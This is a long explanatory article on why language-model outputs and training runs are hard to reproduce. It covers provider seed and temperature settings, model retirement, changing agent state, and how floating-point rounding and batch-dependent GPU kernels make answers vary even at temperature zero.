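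Some developers publish much more. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, trained on public text in the same order. It also released tools that reconstruct the exact sequence of batches, and 154 snapshots of each model taken during training. Most snapshots are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps, so a checker could in principle rerun the steps between two snapshots, less than 1% of the run, and compare the result with the second snapshot.

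### Why the bits rarely match

Two training runs of the same recipe usually end with different weights. Computers round after every operation, so the result of a sum depends on the order in which its terms are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from the left gives 100, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

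Many GPUs work together to train a large model, and the order in which they combine their partial sums can vary from run to run. Different chips or software versions may also group the terms differently. Either change can alter the last digit of a sum through rounding. Since every training step builds on the one before, that difference can grow until two runs produce clearly different weights. The two models will usually get similar test scores but disagree on some individual questions.

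Developers can remove much of this variation, but training then runs somewhat slower. To retrain the seven models that Hatta mentions, researchers replayed the random choices and also found and replaced the GPU operations that gave varying results. The guidance for PyTorch, a widely used training program, covers repeatable training only on a single platform and release. Its developers do not generally guarantee bit-for-bit identical results across types of GPU or versions of the software.

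In a 2024 experiment, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh showed how a third party can check the work of a company paid to train a model, even on a different type of GPU. The company calculates at higher precision than the final model needs and rounds the result after each intermediate step. The checker's GPU may get a slightly different number before rounding, but both numbers nearly always round to the same value. The exceptions lie almost exactly halfway between two possible values, where a tiny difference can change which way they round. The company records which way it rounded in those cases, and the checker follows the record.

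The researchers exactly replicated the training of an image-recognition model with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 model with 117 million, at 32 bits per weight, across three types of NVIDIA GPU. K3 has about 24,000 times as many weights as that GPT-2 model, and repeating its training would take far more machines.

### Reproducible builds

Software already has a standard for this kind of check. A build, the process that turns source code into a working program, is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Projects such as Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, have worked towards reproducible builds for years because they expose a compromised build server that adds something to the program. In June 2026 Hatta proposed extending the standard to AI, with advanced systems that could improve themselves in mind.

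Hatta first requires a complete, machine-readable list of inputs, including the exact training text, the code that prepares it, all settings, the starting weights or their seed, and the internal state of the training program at every snapshot. Retraining from this list should give identical bits. If the model is too large for that, the developer must declare how far a rebuild may differ and which statistical test will be used to check this. The developer must also specify the hardware or supply software that gives the same results on other machines.

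Few users could retrain a large model themselves, so Hatta wants independent organisations to do it, or at least to regenerate the model's answers, and to publish hashes of the results. A system that modifies itself would need a signed log of every change, and each modified version would have to remain reproducible. Hatta admits that no existing design has been shown to meet the reproducibility condition. To keep costs down, the scheme would start with small, specialised models and let checkers repeat only parts of a training run.

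Such a rule would make disputes like the one over Kimi K3 easier to settle. Moonshot would have to publish the exact text it trained on, and checkers could rerun parts of the training to confirm that this text produced the weights. Anyone could then search the text for answers that came from Claude.

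## What providers' temperature and seed settings promise

Repeating a model's training takes the full recipe and a great many GPUs, but most people who want reproducibility only want a hosted model to give the same answer to the same prompt next month, perhaps to test a program built on the model or to let others check a result. They can't see the weights or the servers, and they control only the settings that the provider accepts with each request. Two of those settings, temperature and seed, affect randomness. At temperature zero the program makes no random draws, and with a fixed seed it makes the same draws every time. Either should be enough to repeat an answer if everything else stays the same, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't promise identical answers.

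### OpenAI's seed and fingerprint

OpenAI added a seed setting to its API in November 2023. In *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), the company told developers to pick any whole number and send it with every request, keeping the prompt and all other settings the same. Each answer would come with a system fingerprint, a short code for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. A new fingerprint meant that OpenAI had changed something, which it expected to do a few times a year, and that answers might change too. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched, answers would "mostly be identical". The fingerprint could help explain why an answer differed, but customers could not use it to restore the earlier configuration or find out what had changed.

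OpenAI's own demonstration shows how much variation "mostly" allowed. GPT-3.5 wrote a short news item about a journey to Mars five times with the seed 123 and a temperature of zero, and produced four different versions. Four of the answers were identical for their first 52 words, and then some diverged. The other answer had "Rover" instead of "rover" as its third word and was 113 tokens long, compared with 72 to 81 for the rest. All five had the same fingerprint as five earlier answers that the model wrote without a seed at a temperature of 0.7, although OpenAI writes that the fingerprint changes whenever the customer changes the request settings.

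In OpenAI's comparison, the second set of results used a seed and a lower temperature, and was much more consistent. OpenAI credited the seed, but the improvement probably came from the temperature, because at temperature zero there are no random draws for a seed to fix.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and its *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* compares GPT-4o's answers with and without a seed, keeping the temperature at 0.7. Without a seed, the model wrote three different stories about how the universe began. With the seed set to 42, two of the three stories were identical, and the third matched them for its first 19 words. Microsoft warns that some variation is still "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint match, and that longer answers vary more.

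The longer an answer is, the less likely it is to be reproduced exactly. If each token has a 0.1% chance of differing from the usual one, a 50-token answer matches the usual text in full 95% of the time ($0.999^{50}$), a 500-token answer 61%, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1%. Models that reason at length before they answer can easily write 5,000 tokens.

### Which models still accept the settings

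By late November 2026, OpenAI had marked both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, meaning it no longer recommends them. The promise in *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for its older interface, has the same wording as in 2023: the system makes a "best effort to sample deterministically", and "Determinism is not guaranteed". The page names replacements for several other deprecated settings, but none for these two. As recently as June, OpenAI's *Advanced usage* still recommended the seed and fingerprint for "(mostly) deterministic" outputs.

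OpenAI suggests that new projects use a different interface, the Responses API. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, it has a temperature setting but no seed or fingerprint. The change matters most for agents, which are programs that let a model take actions with tools such as a web search or a database. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra can use tools only through the Responses API, so developers who build agents on these models through OpenAI's API cannot set a seed.

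OpenAI's reference does not list the models that support a seed. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, one participant replied that the seed still worked for GPT-4.1 and other models, but only through the older interface. GPT-4.1 is due to shut down on 14 January 2027. The two models that OpenAI launched the seed with are already gone, going by the dates in its *Deprecations* page. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was due to shut down on 28 September 2026, and the GPT-4 version from the same month no later than 23 October.

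Temperature is disappearing too, especially from reasoning models.

| Model | Temperature setting |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Accepted, from 0 to 2 |
| First GPT-5 models | Only the default of 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not accepted |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Accepted only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Accepted, but not together with top-p |
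| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | Customers cannot change it |
| Google's Gemini models | Accepted, though 0 still allows some variation |

According to the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one developer ran into the GPT-5 restriction while moving a program from GPT-4o mini. The program requested a temperature of 0.1, which the server rejected because it supported only the default value.

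Anthropic also restricted these settings for Claude. Its *Release Notes* for 2025 told customers of Opus 4.1 to set either the temperature or top-p, but not both, and *Request and Response*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, gives the same rule for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Since Opus 4.7, changing either setting from its default has produced an error, according to the blog post *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026). The post also reports Anthropic's comment that a temperature of zero had never guaranteed identical outputs. Opus 5 has the same restriction, according to *Day 0 Support*, part of the documentation for LiteLLM, a program that connects to many providers. Anthropic did not offer a seed even for the models that accepted a temperature.

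Google still lets customers ask for greedy decoding. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that answers at temperature zero are "mostly deterministic, but a small amount of variation is still possible". Google has also offered a seed setting for Gemini models, without guaranteeing identical answers.

A few hosts of open-weight models make a stronger promise. The French cloud company Scaleway tells customers that two identical requests with the same seed and temperature "will generate the same response". A host can keep this promise only if its software removes the small numerical differences between runs, as some serving systems now do.

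When a provider refuses a setting, the developer learns that something is wrong, but software between the developer and the model can hide the problem. OpenRouter ignores a temperature sent to Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, so the request goes through and the model samples as usual. Agno, a software library for building agents, had a worse fault. Its connection to Claude treated a temperature of 0 as an empty field, so the request ran at the default, near 1. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes the correction, made in May 2026. Until then, a developer who asked for the most predictable answers could get ordinary sampling without any warning.

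When the temperature stays at 1, the model samples its hidden reasoning as well as its answer. Two runs may diverge early in the reasoning and reach different conclusions, and the customer cannot see where they diverged.

Providers also have a security reason to withhold these settings. To defend against weight theft, Rinberg and colleagues recommend that providers not let users choose seeds, and that they limit temperature controls to make distillation harder. OpenAI doesn't say in its reference why it dropped the seed setting. A provider can still record the seeds it uses even if customers can't set them.

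### How much answers vary in practice

In an early systematic test, *LLM Stability*, Atil and colleagues (2024) ran six models five times each on eight common tasks, with settings meant to be deterministic. Accuracy differed by up to 10% between runs. A later version, with five models and ten runs, put the largest difference at 15%. No model had the same accuracy in every run on all tasks. The researchers separately counted how often all runs gave the same text and how often they gave the same final answer, so "B" and "The answer is B" count as the same answer but different text. All of these models are now at least two years old.

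To see where answers diverge, Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. They arranged the answers in a tree that forks wherever answers that began alike differ in the next token. OpenAI's Mars stories form a small tree of this kind, with three two-way forks that give four different texts. One fork separates "Rover" from "rover", a second comes after the 52nd word, and a third comes where one story ends and two others continue.

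In the GPT-4o mini tree, about 95% of the points had a single continuation, 5% had two, and 0.2% had more. The variation was concentrated at a few places where the model could plausibly go either way. When the researchers repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, only 0.2% of the points forked. They attribute much of the difference to conditions on OpenAI's servers, which handle many customers at once. The next section explains how that changes a model's arithmetic.

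The 95% is not the chance that a token will repeat. A point that only one answer reaches cannot fork, so answers that have diverged add many unforked points. If 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each all diverged at the first token, the tree would have about 500,000 points and only one fork. Comparing the two trees is more useful than either percentage, although the comparison covers only one prompt, and the models differ as well as the machines.

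In Verma's 2026 experiment, described in the first section, switching on prefix caching changed the wording of between a third and a half of greedy answers. OpenAI now caches prompts automatically, and for GPT-5.6 and later models a customer can turn off the automatic choice of what to cache. Nobody outside the company knows whether its caching affects the wording. If it does, the second of two identical requests could get a different answer because the prompt was cached after the first.

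### What no sampling setting covers

Even a perfect seed would fix only what the model does with a given input, and that input changes more often than customers may realise. Hydari and Iqbal write $S_r$ for the state of an agent at round $r$. It takes in what the user wants, the conversation so far, any stored memory and retrieved documents, the tools on offer, and the surroundings, such as files, databases and the time. The model turns the state into an output $Y_r$. A program reads that output as an action $A_r$, such as a database lookup, and the action brings back an observation $O_r$. All of this goes into the next state:

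$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}.$$

A seed can at best ensure that the same state gives the same output. It has no influence on how the environment produces the observation that follows.

For example, a customer might ask a support agent that handles refunds about a missing parcel on Monday. The agent looks up the order in the database, sees that the parcel is in transit, and asks the customer to wait. On Wednesday the agent gets the same request with the same seed, but the database now lists the parcel as lost, so the agent pays the refund. Both answers are right, and a system that repeated Monday's answer on Wednesday would be faulty.

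Other changes are harder to notice. The provider or the developer may edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. A search may return a new page or the same pages in a different order. If a tool takes too long to reply, the surrounding program may try again or skip the step. Many applications put the date into the prompt, so the input changes from one day to the next. In autumn 2026, OpenAI added an experimental option that regularly reminds its agents of the current time, so no two runs that use it have exactly the same context.

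An agent's own history also causes differences. One different token in round 2 can lead to a different search query, and every later round then starts from a different state. In long conversations, agent software replaces older parts with a shorter version, which is called compaction. OpenAI now does this in the background by default, so the model's input at a given step may depend on whether compaction has finished.

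Hydari and Iqbal recommend that developers save the exact context of each model call and the result of each tool, and feed these back to repeat a run. This is a good way to find out why an agent did something, but it is less useful for predicting what the agent will do in later runs, when the tools will return new results.

### Pinned versions and retired models

Providers also change the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026 to make its answers easier to read and less reliant on bullet points. The model's name stayed the same, so a program that called it could get answers in a new style without any change to its own code.

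Developers can protect themselves by pinning, which means asking for a dated version of a model. GPT-5, for example, is available under its plain name and as gpt-5-2025-08-07. A researcher who used the dated name in September 2025 could return to the same version a year later, whatever OpenAI had released in the meantime. Pinning doesn't control the servers, so answers could still vary in the ways that the Mars stories did. OpenAI will also shut this version down on 11 December 2026, after which requests for it will fail. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement, but that is a different model and does not accept a temperature.

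Some models have no fixed version for users to request. OpenAI writes in *GPT-6 Astra* that snapshots, its term for fixed versions, keep a model's behavior consistent, but the only version it lists there is the undated gpt-6-astra.

OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster schedule. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but three for GPT-4o mini, which Rinberg and colleagues tested. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut the model down on 14 January 2027, and gave no reason for the shorter notice. After that date, outsiders will probably be unable to repeat the 1,000-run experiment. In some cases, OpenAI may agree to run a retired model on dedicated machines for a paying customer.

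The same model can have a different lifespan at another host. In *GPT-6 Astra*, AWS commits to keeping that model until at least 8 September 2027, a year after its launch. Anthropic's retirements work like OpenAI's. When Anthropic withdrew Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 3 on 21 July 2025, all requests to them began returning errors.

Only a downloaded model has no shutdown date, so anyone who saved Kimi K3's files can run the same weights in ten years if they still have a suitable machine.

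| Setting or measure | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | The rule for choosing a token: always the highest score | Small differences in the scores; many reasoning models don't accept it |
| Seed | The random draws | Differences in the scores, and any change to the prompt, settings or model |
| System fingerprint | Nothing, but a new code signals a change at OpenAI | Variation while the code stays the same |
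| Dated model version | The model, until its shutdown date | The servers' arithmetic, the random draws and everything the model reads |
| Saved context and tool results | What the model reads | The model, the random draws and the servers' arithmetic |
| Downloaded weights | The model, for as long as the owner keeps the file | The random draws, and the software and hardware that run it |

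## Why one prompt gave 80 different answers at temperature zero

If a model's answers still vary at temperature zero, the scores behind them must vary. In September 2025, Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times.

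All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, ending in "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". (Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city.) The eight "New York City" answers account for at most eight of the 80 different texts, so at least 72 texts continued with "Queens" and diverged later. The researchers then replaced the kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on a GPU, with batch-invariant ones, whose result for one request does not depend on how many others share its batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

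### Rounding and the order of addition

A computer stores most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and a scale, as in 1.25 × 10³. As in training, rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. With three digits, adding 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1000, because 1004 rounds back to 1000 at every step. Adding the fours first gives 1012, which rounds to 1010.

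More digits make the errors smaller but don't remove them. Thinking Machines added 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their four negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic they got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

Language models usually run at much lower precision. The common format BF16 uses 16 bits per number, of which only 7 hold the digits after the leading one. That gives between two and three decimal digits, so the three-digit example is close to what a GPU does. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, but adding each to 1 in turn gives exactly 1, because BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

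Each logit is a sum of this kind, often with thousands of terms, and every earlier layer does many similar sums. Adding the terms in a different order can therefore change the last digits of a logit.

### How other requests change the order

A GPU kernel divides additions among many cores that work at the same time. A large batch has enough separate sums for each core to compute whole ones. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then combine their results. If every result is rounded to three significant digits, a single core that adds 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4 in order gets 1000. If one core holds the 1000 while another adds up the fours, the total is 1010. GPU libraries contain many such kernels and select one according to the size of the calculation.

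Thinking Machines demonstrated this with a single matrix multiplication. They multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, once on its own and once as part of a block of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows don't affect the result, but on the GPU the two results differed by as much as 1,669. Each number in the results was a sum of 4,096 products, each of which could be as large as a million.

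According to *CoRun* (2026), modern servers add new requests and remove finished ones between model steps, so the batch on a busy server changes constantly. Its shape depends on when requests arrive, how long their prompts are and how much of each answer has been generated. Thinking Machines points out that the server as a whole can still be deterministic, since exactly the same set of requests would always produce the same output. But each customer controls only their own request and can't see the others.

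How a server divides a single request can also change the order of additions. In the attention step, a model adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens, which the kernel handles in blocks. Suppose a block holds 32 tokens, and the server has stored results for 80 tokens and must process 48 new ones. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. If it handles all 128 tokens together, it needs only four, so the additions are grouped differently. This may be why Verma's answers changed with prefix caching, which reuses stored results.

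Server load also affects test scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) scored the same instruction repeatedly on servers with varying load. On school mathematics problems, which need long answers, up to 9.8% of items changed between right and wrong from one run to another, and accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. On two tasks that only required sorting short texts into categories, at most 1.5% of items changed.

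Some changes in batch size make no difference. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested small models and found identical statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the GPU used the same kernel for all three. With texts of 512 tokens, one model gave identical scores at every batch size they tried. With texts of 384 tokens, a batch of 32 still made no difference, but batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the two highest scores at more than half of the positions. Testing only the longer texts would have missed the problem. On Apple's graphics chips, the same operation gave bitwise identical results whatever the batch, so batch dependence comes from how programmers write the kernels and is not an unavoidable result of rounding.

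### The explanation from thread order

Until 2025, many people blamed the way GPUs run thousands of small tasks, called threads, in parallel. Threads finish in an unpredictable order. If each adds its contribution to a shared total as soon as it is ready, the order of addition changes from run to run, and so does the rounding. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) listed rounding and unreliable GPU calculations among several hypotheses and called the cause "still controversial". Thinking Machines quotes the thread explanation from a paper by Yuan and colleagues as the common view. The blogger Willison found Thinking Machines' case against it convincing.

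The thread explanation is partly right. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition, and some GPU programs add numbers in whatever order the threads finish. They use an operation called an atomic add, which guarantees that every number is included in the total but doesn't fix the order. Thinking Machines names two common examples, PyTorch's scatter_add and the backward step of a method called FlashAttention. The backward step is part of training, which is one reason exact retraining is difficult.

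The explanation fails for the forward pass, the calculation that turns a prompt into logits. Thinking Machines reports that a typical forward pass contains no atomic adds. Because there are many sums to do at once, each core can usually complete whole sums by itself. When a kernel has to split a sum, it can combine the pieces in a fixed order. For example, it can divide 100 numbers into five groups of 20, add up the groups in parallel, and then add the five totals one after another.

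This may not be true of every library. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, describe an older way of splitting a matrix multiplication in which the partial sums do arrive in random order. But they say that repeated runs on a single device typically match.

Several tests support this. Thinking Machines ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU and got the same bits every time. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a set of texts through a model with half a billion weights, one text at a time, and recorded which token scored highest at each of 32,640 positions. Repeating the run gave the same token at every position, but running the texts in batches of 32 changed 62 tokens. The strongest evidence is the Feynman experiment. The batch-invariant kernels also divide their work among many threads,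 so if a random finishing order had caused the variation, the 1,000 answers generated with them would still have differed.

### From a rounding error to a different word

Most rounding errors have no visible effect, because greedy decoding only needs to know which score is highest. All 62 changed tokens in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test came from positions where the two highest logits were less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of the positions were that close. In a further test on the same model, they compared number formats:

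| Format | Bits for the digits | Smallest difference between runs | Tokens changed, out of 32,640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0 |

Each extra fraction bit halves the step between neighbouring numbers, so FP16, which has three more than BF16, is eight times finer. Rounding can still change the answer in FP32, but only when the two leading scores are almost exactly equal.

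Yuan and colleagues show a case where two runs of a model diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The lead of almost six percentage points in the first run corresponds to a difference of only 0.125 between the logits. That is a single BF16 step for numbers between 16 and 32, so one rounding step was apparently enough to remove the lead.

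The Feynman answers probably split in the same way. The two continuations must have had almost equal scores, and eight of the 1,000 requests reached that point in batches whose arithmetic put "New York City" ahead. Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, so this result does not mean the model gave "New York City" a probability of 0.8%.

Larger models behave similarly. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched requests with a reference run that used batch-invariant arithmetic, for five models on mathematics and programming problems. Counting only up to the first difference in each answer, 0.3 to 1.3% of tokens changed. In the four models not built for reasoning, the token from the other run was always among the three highest-scoring candidates. Even at 0.3% per token, only about 5% of 1,000-token answers would match the reference in full.

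Chu and colleagues also checked whether small errors build up unnoticed over the course of an answer. They compared the KV cache, the intermediate results that the server stores for each token, with the reference run's. The difference stayed at the same low level until the first changed token, then jumped more than fortyfold in Llama 3.1 8B. The answers therefore split at a single token, where the order of two nearly tied candidates flips, rather than drifting apart gradually.

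### How far the probabilities move

Comparing texts misses changes in the probabilities that don't alter a word, so Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured the probabilities directly in *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026). They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion weights, from Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, on three types of NVIDIA GPU and one Huawei chip. Each model answered a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, alongside 1, 3, 7 or 15 other randomly chosen questions. They ran each configuration 50 times in BF16 and recorded the ten most probable tokens at every step, stopping where the answers diverged.

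For about 90% of these tokens, the highest and lowest probabilities over the 50 runs were less than 0.01% apart. For roughly 1%, the range reached 5%. The 90% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the ten tokens at any step have a probability near zero and can vary little. The variation was concentrated in tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

The softmax function explains this pattern. When a token's logit changes by a small amount $\delta$, at temperature 1 its probability $p$ changes by about

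$$\Delta p \approx p\,(1-p)\,\delta.$$

The logits varied by similar amounts whether the token was likely or unlikely. If a logit moves by one BF16 step of 0.0625, a token with a probability of 0.5 gains or loses about 1.6 percentage points, while a token at 0.99 gains or loses only 0.06 points. Rounding therefore matters most where the model has several good candidates, such as "Queens" and "New York City", and hardly at all where it is completing a word. At higher temperatures, the same shifts can change which token a fixed seed selects, as in the weather example.

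The results were similar on all four chips and for four versions of Google's Gemma 3 with between 270 million and 12 billion weights. Fu and colleagues conclude that a model's sensitivity depends mainly on how long its answers are and how often its top candidates for the next word have nearly equal probabilities. If so, a developer could estimate the risk from the probabilities in a single run instead of repeating the run many times. However, they tested only English exam questions on single GPUs, and a large commercial model normally runs across several.

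Fu and colleagues attribute the variation partly to thread scheduling, but they deliberately changed the other questions in the batch between runs. Those questions have different lengths, which probably changed the shape of the calculation, so the measurements fit Thinking Machines' explanation at least as well.

### Other GPUs, more GPUs and longer answers

Someone who tries to repeat a published result often uses different hardware and batch sizes. Yuan and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, always with greedy decoding. They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU (NVIDIA's A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batches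 of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation over the 12 configurations on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Answer length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 points | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 points | 6.0 | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
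| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 1.3 | 0 | 119 tokens |

The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's summary is a standard deviation, not the difference between the best and worst results, which is larger. For 12 scores to have a standard deviation of 9.2 points, the highest and lowest must differ by at least six of the 30 problems, which is more than enough to reverse a comparison between two models.

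AIME is an extreme case because it has so few problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, more than 90% of the first model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy still had a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, so most of the differences in wording did not change the final answer, as in Verma's caching test.

Reasoning models are affected most, largely because their answers are longer. Yuan and colleagues allowed them up to 32,768 tokens per answer and the other models 2,048, so the answer lengths in the table are not directly comparable. Near-ties may also be more common in reasoning. Chu and colleagues found that the one reasoning model they measured changed between 1.0 and 1.2% of its tokens, while the others mostly stayed below 0.9%. This difference is modest per token but adds up over a long answer.

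Yuan and colleagues also tested hardware effects separately for one model. Its token probabilities varied more on four GPUs than on two, probably because splitting the work further creates more partial sums to combine. They varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S, and more with smaller batches than with larger ones. Fu and colleagues found the opposite effect of batch size, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw almost no trend from 2 to 64. The three studies used different models, software and measures. Batch size acts through the choice of kernel, so there is no strong reason to expect a steady trend in either direction.

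The type of GPU can affect the output partly because software often picks the fastest kernel by timing several candidates on the machine it runs on. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on an A100, an L40S and an H100, all three got the same settings for only three of nine calculation shapes. NVIDIA's tensor cores, the units that multiply blocks of numbers, also round differently from one generation to the next, in ways the company does not document. Changing the software alone can change the output too. Verma switched only the code that computes attention, keeping the same model and serving program, and got different text for 39 to 55% of prompts.

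Differences between machines can come from the prompt as well as the arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts that would otherwise have given matching answers on different GPUs gave different ones. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware.

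Yuan and colleagues recommend using FP32 for a single greedy run, which takes roughly twice the memory and time. They recommend that researchers with enough compute instead sample many answers per problem and report the average. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME in BF16, going from 16 to 64 sampled answers per problem cut the standard deviation between configurations from 1.7 to 0.4 points.

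### What expert routing may add

Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, like Kimi K3. Its full name, Qwen3-235B-A22B, indicates that it uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion weights for each token, under the naming convention that *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called the router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The batch could also affect the answer through this routing.

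Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that when each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, as in some designs, tokens from different requests compete for places. A request's result then depends on the whole batch, even in exact arithmetic. The 2023 study of ChatGPT included this among its hypotheses, although OpenAI had not published the model's design. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that one request could cause an error in another this way, but only when the limits were tight. This competition doesn't occur if the server sends every token to the experts its router ranks highest.

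Rounding can also affect the router directly. If two experts are nearly tied for the last available slot, a tiny change in their scores replaces one with the other, and a different part of the model processes the token. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, using Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller relative of the Feynman model. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with the program SGLang, then passed the same text through another program, Megatron. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

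They then measured how far apart the two programs' token probabilities were using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. It was 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a "dense" model, which uses all its weights for every token. When they forced Megatron to use the experts that SGLang had chosen, the mixture-of-experts model's divergence fell to 0.00075, so routing caused most of the extra difference. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the same amplification. But these measurements compare two different programs, and two batch sizes in the same program may differ much less.

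There is little direct evidence on batches. Verma compared the dense model Qwen3-8B with the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B in five batch settings and found only that the mixture-of-experts model was at least as variable. It looked clearly more variable at first, but that difference did not hold up in a repeat test.

The Feynman experiment rules out competition for places as the cause there, because batch-invariant arithmetic would not have stopped that competition. It can't show whether the rounding errors changed the words through the router or only through the final scores, since the new kernels removed both effects. The problem also occurs without expert routing. All four models in Yuan and colleagues' study are dense, and their answers varied too.

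Some developers may accept batch dependence in exchange for speed. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) proposes choosing some of a token's experts according to the rest of the batch, so that the server runs fewer experts at each step. With that method, the answer to one request would depend by design on the other requests in the batch, and batch-invariant kernels could not prevent it.

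## Serving systems that always return the same answer

The answers about Richard Feynman varied because other requests on the server changed the order in which the GPUs added numbers. A server can prevent this by using kernels that always add in the same order. It can also keep its usual fast kernels and either control their inputs or check their results afterwards. Each method makes the server somewhat slower.

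### Kernels that always add in the same order

Only operations that add many numbers together depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines counted three in a model that runs on one GPU: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention.

Normalization divides the list of numbers for each token by a measure of the list's size, which requires summing the squares of the numbers. Ordinary kernels may split each sum among several cores when the batch is small, but the batch-invariant kernel always computes it on a single core. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but a small batch doesn't take long to process.

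Matrix multiplication produces a grid of sums, and each core computes one block of the grid. Ordinary libraries vary the block size and the GPU instruction with the shape of the batch, but Thinking Machines' kernel used one combination for every shape. It was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library, and the slowdown was greatest on very small batches.

Attention is harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens in a conversation. Some of these tokens are already in the KV cache and others are new, so the kernel adds the new ones to the cache before treating them all as one sequence. In a long conversation, several cores share each sum. Ordinary software chooses a number of pieces and divides the tokens evenly, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 in one batch and two pieces of 500 in another. With a fixed piece size of 256, the same tokens always form three pieces of 256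 and one of 232. A longer conversation has more pieces, but the batch doesn't affect where the tokens are divided.

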